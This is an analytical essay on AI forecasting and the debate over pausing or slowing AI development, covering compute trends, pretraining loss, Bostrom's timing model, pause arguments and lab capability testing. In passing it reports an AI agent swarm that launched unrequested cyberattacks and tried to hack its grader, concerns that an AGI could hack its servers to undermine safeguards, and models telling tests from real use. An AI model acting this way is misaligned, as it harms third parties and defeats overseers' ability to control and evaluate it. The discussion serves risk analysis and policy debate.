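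Two years later, CSET predicted that growth in computing power would slow because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating processors. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as a well-known model from 2012, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 3,000 times as many, or 3.6-fold growth a year. The comparison is rough because developers don't publish figures for many of the newest models, but growth seems to have slowed as CSET predicted.

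CSET was less accurate about how this would affect AI. It expected researchers to turn to methods for specific applications, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But ChatGPT appeared later that year, and general-purpose models kept improving.

In late 2024, many people thought pretraining had stopped producing large improvements. Obsolete gathered the evidence at the time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It also reported that researchers were running out of good data and that synthetic data was making the new model resemble older ones.

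AI then began to improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with about 6 for non-reasoning models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd dates the speed-up to early 2024 and notes that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall.

The plateau seems to have been real, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of its progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

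Each of these predictions identified a real difficulty, but AI kept improving anyway. If we apply Laplace's rule of succession to these three obstacles that failed to stop progress, the next has a 1 / (3 + 2), or 20%, chance of stopping it. This is a crude guess, because the obstacles differed and there were only three. The record is a reason to doubt confident predictions that progress will stop, but it is far too short to rule that out.

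### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining at OpenAI sped up again in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers show the model the first three words and record the probability *p* it gives to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in the test and calculate

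loss = average of −ln(*p*).

A lower loss is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively. The last model's gains in mathematics were far more impressive than one might expect from the rise from 40% to 47%.

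*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) examines the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, or about three or four years at the old one. Pachocki thinks 2027 could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining like the recent one in mathematics.

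A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the fast decline in loss should slow once the backlog runs out. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and it also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that loss has been falling at Anthropic too, but this doesn't settle whether OpenAI's acceleration will last.

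Even if gw is right, the data are strong evidence that pretraining had not reached a permanent limit in 2024. If pretraining stalled again, AI would probably keep improving, but more slowly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same would hold for the leading labs' private models.

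### How a possible stall widens a forecast

Most of these limits would take effect only after several more years of growth. Progress could stay fast until then, so the yearly chance of AI crossing the risk threshold might be high for a few years and then fall if AI had not yet crossed it. A forecast that allows for this puts much more probability on distant dates than one that assumes steady progress.

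Suppose the yearly hazard is 15% from 2027 through 2030. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The chance that AI has not crossed the threshold by the end of 2030 is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. If progress then stalls and the hazard falls to 4%, the chance of no crossing by the end of a later year *y* is

0.85⁴ × 0.96^(*y* − 2030).

The probability that dangerous AI has not yet arrived first falls below 50% in 2032, the median, and below 10% in 2071. If the hazard stays at 15% a year, the median is 2031 and the 90% point is 2041. The stall delays the median by one year and the 90% point by 30 years.

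Nobody knows whether a stall will happen, so a forecaster should average the two cases. The table gives the results for different chances of a stall after 2030, including the 20% from Laplace's rule.

| Chance of a stall after 2030 | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2031 | 2041 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2045 |
| 50% | 2031 | 2055 |
| 100% | 2032 | 2071 |

Two people could agree completely about the next four years and still differ by decades on when the chance that AI has become dangerous will reach 90%, because one thinks a stall is more likely than the other does. A stall might also end when someone finds a way round the obstacle, which would again raise the yearly chance of AI becoming dangerous and make the 90% date earlier.

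The chance that AI crosses the threshold by the end of 2030 is 48% in every row. A stall after that date would not change that chance, however long it lasted.

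## The case for slowing down late, or not at all

People can choose when to begin a deliberate slowdown, unlike one caused by a chip shortage or a market crash. Many who fear advanced AI want to wait to start one until AI is close to the risk threshold. Others oppose any deliberate slowdown.

Much of the argument goes back to March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, did not support that letter, though he supported a later one that compared the extinction risk from AI to the risks from nuclear weapons and pandemics. In a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the big question was what would happen during the pause.

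### Safety research close to the threshold

Shulman expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. Safety researchers might then have only two months for a task that needs six. Four extra months at that point would triple their time, while adding them to the preceding ten years would increase it by only about 3%.

A month of research may also teach more when the AI is more advanced. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* uses the name "Surgical Pause" for a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have better models to experiment on. Dario Amodei made a similar point about the 2023 letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

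Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, was more positive about the models of 2023. Its post on the letter said that GPT-4 had opened a golden age for alignment research, and that ideally AI development would slow down at once and slow further later. But the post gave the highest priority to stopping when the next model could make humans obsolete.

Someone who accepts all this could still want to pause both now and later. The case for waiting also depends on whether an early pause would make a later one shorter or less likely.

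### What an early pause could use up

A lab that pauses alone uses up its lead over its rivals. If it is six months ahead and pauses for four, it can pause for only two more when AI becomes dangerous, unless it rebuilds its lead. Planned Obsolescence pointed out that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would have affected almost no lab except OpenAI, because few others could have trained anything larger than GPT-4 in that time. Competitors could have used the pause to catch up, and OpenAI might then have trained an even larger model than planned to get ahead again.

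Shulman applies the same reasoning to countries. He thinks the best outcome would be an international agreement on the pace of progress, and the next best would be a race with a clear leader, who could spend six or twelve months on safety. The worst would be a very close race between companies. In a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down without a firm agreement, China would close the gap and both countries would be less able to be cautious later.

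A commenter called Larks gave three ways this could be wrong. China might gain such a large lead that it had more room for caution than anyone had before. It might pause too, because it felt less need to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling in American chips. Shulman saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to narrow. Larks also asked whether it would be good news if China alone paused. Most Americans who fear AI would probably say yes, which suggests that the risk from a narrower gap isn't the only thing that matters.

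Political support could run out as well. Shulman put an early pause far down the list of things to ask of policymakers, because it would do little for safety and greatly annoy people who don't fear AI. He expected support to grow once there was clear evidence of dangerous abilities. Planned Obsolescence raised the concern that if labs went straight back to building powerful models after six months, people would think the pause had been for show. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, replied to Sharpe that what is politically realistic depends partly on what people ask for, and that trying to time a pause perfectly is itself unrealistic. Katja Grace of AI Impacts also argues for stopping now.

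None of them has much evidence about whether an early pause would use up support or build it. A pause in 2023 would probably have looked unnecessary by now, since no catastrophe followed GPT-4. The argument for waiting is weaker if the threshold is near, because a pause now would already be a late one. A near threshold also leaves less time to arrange a pause. If AI goes from alarming to uncontrollable within months, governments may see persuasive evidence too late to agree on anything.

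### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei's September essay gives two main reasons for slowing down now. The first is that recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer.

The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

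Amodei also thinks extra time is now worth more, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

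The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Demis Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. But the White House later drew up an accord that, according to Amodei, supports steps similar to the first part of his plan.

Amodei still believes that democracies can slow AI only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Bauschard objects that Amodei doesn't say what the lead consists of. Slightly better models don't automatically give a country better drones, because it also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. If Bauschard is right, losing a few months' lead in models may be less dangerous than Amodei suggests.

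In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic would delay its next training run, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. They disagree about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs only an extra year or two, the lead might cover a useful part of that time. If it needs ten years, only an agreement that includes China could provide them, and saving the lead for a later slowdown would not help much.

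### How an overhang builds up

A pause can also lose some of its effect after it ends. Suppose governments ban only large training runs for two years. Factories would keep making AI chips, companies would keep buying them to run existing models, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms through small experiments. When the ban ended, labs could use the new chips and algorithms all at once.

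At the earlier growth rates of 2.5-fold a year for computing power and threefold for algorithms, after two years labs have

2.5² × 3² ≈ 56

times as much effective compute available as at the start. They would have had the same amount without the pause, but would have used it in several steps, with time to test each new model. With the pause, the increase could come in a single training run.

The table shows how this changes when the pause also covers chips or research. The last column shows how far labs remain behind where they would have been without a pause.

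| What continues during a two-year pause | Growth in available effective compute | Delay that remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and algorithm research | 56-fold | None |
| Chip production, with research at half speed | 19-fold | 6–7 months |
| Algorithm research only | 9-fold | 11 months |
| Chip production only | 6-fold | 13 months |
| Neither | None | 24 months |

The rebound would probably be slower than this. A large training run takes months, and during the ban researchers couldn't have tested methods that work only at large scale. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models. But researchers could meanwhile put more computing power into small experiments, which would speed up the rebound.

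A short pause close to the threshold creates little overhang, because after two months the available effective compute would be only 1.4 times as large as at the start.

A pause can be useful even if AI progress later rebounds completely. If AI would otherwise have crossed the risk threshold in 18 months, a two-year ban on large training runs would delay the crossing by at least six months. If the threshold was five years away, the ban would not delay the crossing at all, and it could be worse than no ban. Safety researchers would still have five years, but they would spend two of them working with older models and then face a sudden jump in capabilities.

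Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argued in a Twitter thread quoted in the comments on Planned Obsolescence's post that governments could avoid a jump by lifting a ban gradually, but a war might make them lift it suddenly. Fear of a jump could also lead them to keep extending the ban, which would make the overhang larger.

AI training has never paused for long, so there is no rebound to measure, but OpenAI's pretraining record may be a rough substitute. If gw is right that the company was catching up, the acceleration in 2026 shows how quickly a backlog can take effect.

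### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to wait before building superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist (a "person-affecting" standpoint). In his model, they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live about 1,400 more years on average.

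If the only choices were to launch superintelligence now or never, and *x* was the chance that it would kill everyone, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

The model becomes more useful when people can wait for safety research. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). Let *P*(*t*) be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens after *t* years. Expected remaining life is then

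(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁.

The first part is the life people can expect before launch. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long life that follows.

If safety research cuts the risk by a fraction *r* each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*), where *k* = −ln(1 − *r*).

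Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Then *k* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, another year of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points, but a similar share of people who would otherwise have survived would die while waiting. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to 18.6%.

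Bostrom also tries discounting, which counts a year of life for less the further away it is. This makes a life of 1,400 years less valuable, so there is less reason to hurry:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | From 20%, with 3% discounting | From 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
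| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the top row, safety research makes little progress, so waiting doesn't help much. Without discounting, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. With discounting and a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years, but it drops to zero if life after launch is also twice as good as life now.

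A more detailed version separates the time before AGI is possible from a pause between then and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI, at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after it, and by 25% over the next year. Progress then slows again. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best pauses after AGI becomes possible:

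| When AGI becomes possible | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

In Bostrom's model, the later AGI arrives, the shorter the best pause, because safety research has already reduced the risk. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice would often be to bring it forward. With AGI five years away and a 20% risk, for example, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been possible. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the model does not by itself support any particular policy.

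Safety tests can change these waits. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, suppose nobody knows whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Without tests, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 20%. With regular tests, the average pause grows to 3.2 years and the risk falls to about 17%. Tests reduce the risk only if the people in charge let a bad result stop the launch.

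### Objections to the model

The brief pauses depend heavily on how Bostrom divides safety progress into phases. The pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end exactly when research slows from one assumed rate to the next. If the burst of fast progress lasted three years instead of 16 months, the best pause would often be longer. Nobody has studied a real AGI, so there is no evidence about how long such a burst would last.

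The model's death rate is also too high for the near future. Bostrom reports that about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and face the same risk of dying every year, but most people alive today are young and will have a low risk for decades. With a yearly risk of 0.76%, the wait in the 20% case with a 10% yearly fall grows from eight months to about 11 years. The correct wait is shorter, because death rates rise as people age, but it is still years.

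The biggest ethical objection is that the model leaves out future generations. Bostrom leaves them for later work and acknowledges that counting them can justify very long delays. If the goal is humanity's survival and other dangers carry an illustrative 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best wait in the 20% case would be about 29 years. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over 10 million years.

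Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* criticises that reasoning for treating people alive today as replaceable and for assuming that civilisation would be just as valuable after a million years of delay. Barnett finds this assumption odd, because people who fear misaligned AI usually think human values are fragile, and values could also drift over a million years. This is a good objection to a million-year delay, but a much weaker one to a delay of ten years.

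The best launch date varies even among people alive today. An 80-year-old with heart disease has far more reason to accept a 20% risk than a healthy child. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old, ill or poor. But children would lose most if a launch killed everyone, and they have no say in the decision.

It may also be impossible to stop at the point Bostrom prefers. In the model, all the danger comes at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished AGI for as long as they like, but Shulman worries that an AI at this stage could hack the servers it runs on and undermine its safeguards. If so, building AGI sooner would also bring that danger sooner. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a leader that paused for 1.3 years would probably fall behind its rivals.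 Stopping at the right point also requires someone to notice that AGI has arrived.

### The case against any deliberate slowdown

People who oppose every slowdown often begin with the benefits it would delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. But the delay would still save more people alive today than it let die if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. New treatments also need trials and factories, so the delay would lead to fewer than 62 million deaths. The delayed benefits are therefore a decisive objection only if the risk is very small or a delay would do little to reduce it.

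An early pause does much more harm if the threshold is distant. A pause that begins 20 years too soon must either last 20 years or end before it is useful. In the meantime, people would go without improvements to AI that was not yet dangerous.

Barnett mainly worries that a pause might never end. In 2023 he gave a 10–50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by at least ten years compared with a free market, with no fixed end date. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close every plant. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar concern about the 2023 letter in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), asking what proof would be enough for progress to resume. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove an AI safe within decades, because the AI might hide its intentions.

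Barnett also mentions two moratoriums that ended fairly soon, the 1974 pause in some genetic engineering research and a 2014 pause in research that made viruses more dangerous. A pause with a fixed end date, or with a test that researchers know how to carry out, would be less likely to become permanent than one that required proof of safety.

A long ban could also concentrate power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given result falls about 240-fold in five years, so eventually a small group could train dangerous AI with cheap equipment. Barnett thinks stopping this for more than a few decades might require a global police state that monitors researchers as well as data centres. Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight and more danger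 of a coup.

This is a serious objection to a ban lasting decades, but a weaker one to a pause of a year or two, when few organisations can train the most advanced models. An AI race could also concentrate power, since a single company or government might win. Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality well. The incident that alarmed Amodei is more concrete evidence of misalignment, though it did little damage.

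The remaining objection is that rivals would continue. Cowen warned that a slowdown would harm American national security. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and that the more limited safety rules they propose would reduce the United States' advantage by perhaps 1–2%. That is a good defence of those rules, but not of a country pausing alone.

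Barnett doubts that AI labs are trapped in a race. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, he argued that a lab's founders would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they already have good reason to be careful. On this view, labs move fast because they think the risk is low. But founders who take a 5% risk of extinction impose the same risk on everyone, and they stand to gain far more money and fame than most people. A lab that expects its rivals to continue also has less reason to stop, even if it thinks the risk is high.

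A treaty that included China would address much of the objection about rivals. Shulman opposes a pause by the United States alone, but said he might feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. Governments have time to negotiate such a treaty and work out how to verify compliance if the threshold is decades away, but they would have to start almost immediately if it is a year or two away.

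## The case for stopping now because nobody can locate the threshold

Some people who fear AI think governments should act at once because nobody can tell whether the threshold is decades away or only a year or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take this view in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the book's website. In its full form, the argument has four premises:

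1. If misaligned AI crosses the risk threshold, people cannot undo it.
2. Nobody knows when AI will cross it.
3. There may be no clear sign beforehand.
4. Stopping AI development takes time.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should want to begin stopping before they know that the threshold is near. To conclude that we should stop now, they must also think there is a substantial chance that the threshold is already close, since somebody could have accepted the same four premises in 1990.

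Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping now because nobody knows where the threshold is. They liken humanity to a person sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. They say AI development could get out of control once AI can automate all AI research, and that this might happen quietly inside a lab. They compare AI with primate brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' but are built much the same way, with no extra part that makes people clever. Someone looking only at the brains couldn't have told which species would walk on the moon. Similarly, AI engineers can't predict a new system's specific abilities before running it.

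The brain comparison is good evidence that a modest change in size can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice in time. An observer who watched what early humans did, instead of examining their brains, would have seen stone tools and fire long before rockets. AI developers can also watch what their systems do, though they may have only months to interpret it.

### How far ahead people can see

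In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes his own similar image of a driver doing 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that they can hardly see their own hand. He had compared Amodei's September essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei's second essay, he decided that 85 km/h would have been fairer, because Anthropic had promised only to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If AI needs six more generations to escape control, those waits add 6 × 14 = 84 days.

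Whether the driver must stop or only slow down depends on how thick the fog is. On a dry road, a car needs about 45 metres to brake from 90 km/h, 40 metres from 85 and 14 metres from 50, not counting the driver's reaction time. Slowing to 50 could save a driver who can see 30 metres ahead, but it won't save one who can't see their own hand.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against building superintelligence, accepts this point in an essay that calls for stopping AI now. He says we might see the cliff in time if we moved very slowly, and that there may be no cliff at all. But he doubts that we can see far ahead at today's speed. Forecasters rely on trends in test scores, which don't measure what matters most, and a new training method could break those trends. Tests for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could also miss unknown ones, just as a chess player facing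 a much stronger opponent can expect to lose without knowing how.

Krueger thinks that waiting until the last moment to stop works only if people know where the threshold is, stop before they reach it, and keep anyone from disabling the means of stopping until then. If each of these had an independent 70% chance, the plan would have about a 34% chance of working (0.7³). The 70% is invented, and the chances probably aren't independent, since a government that knew where the threshold was would also try harder to stop. Krueger also thinks stopping gets harder every day, as AI companies grow richer and more of society comes to depend on their products.

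### Grace's answers to people who would wait

In mid-2026, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote a short post to people who want to pause AI eventually, but not yet. For four of their reasons, she offered an alternative that she considers at least as likely to be true.

People who would delay a pause want the most advanced AI possible to study during it. Grace replies that nobody can pause at the exact moment they choose, because slowing down will take a while and AI will keep getting more dangerous in the meantime.

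One commenter thought this answer was weak because the US government had just shown, with its controls on Anthropic's model Fable, that it could act fast. The commenter thought officials could get perhaps 80% of the way to a proper pause by telling the big American labs to stop and working out the details later. Others replied that an emergency order might come after AI was already out of control, while a preventive ban would go through a long debate. The commenter agreed that political will takes time to build and that people should start now. The objection weakens Grace's claim about the brakes but leaves most of her case for an early start intact. It also applies to only one country, and an international agreement would take longer.

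Another reason for waiting is that there may be only enough "pausing credit" for a few months, which people should save for when it matters. Grace thinks a pause now would make a later one more likely, because the main obstacle today is the belief that pausing is impossible. It would also be unwise to try something this important for the first time in an emergency.

Her critics pointed to the pandemic, when scientists learned to develop and distribute vaccines quickly but opponents of lockdowns also had years to organise, so it isn't obvious that governments could now impose a lockdown more easily. Another commenter worried that if a pause came while the risk was still low, China might catch up and lobbyists could say, probably correctly, that the pause had achieved little. This commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

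A pause now would probably do more to help a later one if it set up inspectors and a way to track chips, because governments could use them again even if the first pause was unpopular. If labs simply held back for a few months, governments would have much less to reuse. One commenter noted that governments could also prepare the inspections and chip tracking now and pause later.

Some people fear a backlash if AI development pauses and no danger appears. Grace thinks the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing that institutions can control it. A reader objected that people's feelings are mixed, given how many download AI apps, but neither the reader nor Grace cited polls.

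The last reason is that today's models aren't dangerous. Grace replies that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that we can't tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that they are improving very fast. If we wait to start until we are confident that a model is dangerous, we will be far too late.

Several readers complained that Grace never defines "pause". It could mean a cap on large training runs, a ban on new data centres or a halt to public releases, which might make things worse because labs would continue in private with less outside scrutiny. A defender read her as asking people what pause they would support later and why they don't support it now. That is a fair challenge to someone who hopes for a global treaty, but it works less well against someone who wants the leading lab to use a six-month lead for safety work near the threshold, because the lab can use that lead only once.

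According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

### How labs test for dangerous abilities

The leading labs set their own risk thresholds without claiming to know where the real one is. OpenAI does this in a document it calls a preparedness framework, and Anthropic in a responsible scaling policy. These documents name dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, and the safeguards a lab must have before its models reach a given level of each ability. Testers give each new model tasks that stand in for these abilities. The lab carries on if the model clearly fails, but has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back if it does well. Labs can leave a margin by adding an early warning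 level below the one that worries them.

A test may understate what a model can do. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, notes in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* that these frameworks don't really account for how much computation a model gets while it works. This hardly mattered for GPT-3, which couldn't have done much more with a budget of $10 million. It matters for models that can try again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

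1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 0.1%, a tester who allows 10 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing a success. Someone who pays for 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance, and a well-funded lab or government could pay for far more.

Even a threshold with a number attached can be hard to apply. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's research speed-up in August was too close to 2 to show whether AI had doubled the speed of research. In October, METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence but was still significantly uncertain about how to combine it, as were Anthropic's researchers. If people with that much access can't agree on whether AI has crossed a threshold, outsiders have little hope of doing so.

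Old tests also stop being useful. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the scores.

Statisticians have a partial solution, which Anthropic used in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. They put models and tests on a common scale, so that harder tests can take over from easier ones. In a simple version, a model with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

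1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))).

Gaining one unit of ability raises a model's score on a test from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%, which a tester could mistake for a plateau. The same gain would be clear on a harder test.

An index like this can show how fast AI is improving, but nobody knows which score is dangerous. A steady rise can also produce a sudden change in what AI can do. Suppose a task has 500 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent:

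| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 61% |

Someone who tested only whole tasks would see almost nothing until the last two rows, but could have seen the jump coming by measuring single steps. So testers can avoid this kind of surprise if they know which task is dangerous and what steps it consists of. They have a rough idea of this for a cyberattack, but much less of one for a takeover of the world.

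Researchers have also been slow to notice changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, using scores from models released as late as November 2025. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in about February 2026, but the public learned of it only in November. If the risk threshold is less than a year away, a nine-month delay could use up most of the warning time.

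AI abilities have often arrived earlier than forecast. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did it in July of that year. Forecasts in mathematics have since missed by even more. The record is more mixed outside such tests, since company leaders' predictions have tended to come true months late. A plan to stop with five years to spare could absorb an error of a year or two that would ruin a plan to stop in the final months.

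People may not react even when AI passes a famous milestone. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, was a goal for decades. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes it "whooshing by" while daily life carried on. That milestone was harmless, so it mostly shows that AI's abilities can change without visibly changing the world.

Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

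### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Labs might not need to find the threshold if they could agree to stop at fixed points and check whether it was safe to go on. Pachocki proposed this in November. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so labs could use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and it falls as prediction improves. Labs would commit to staying above a certain perplexity until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read models' written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit.

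Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

A perplexity limit wouldn't show where the danger is. Pachocki doesn't know which transformative abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and says "we may not be testing for them today". Yudkowsky responded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

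*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes another problem, which is that labs divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.2 tokens per word, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other uses 1.5, its loss per token is 0.8, so it seems much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that labs could easily adjust for this, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens.

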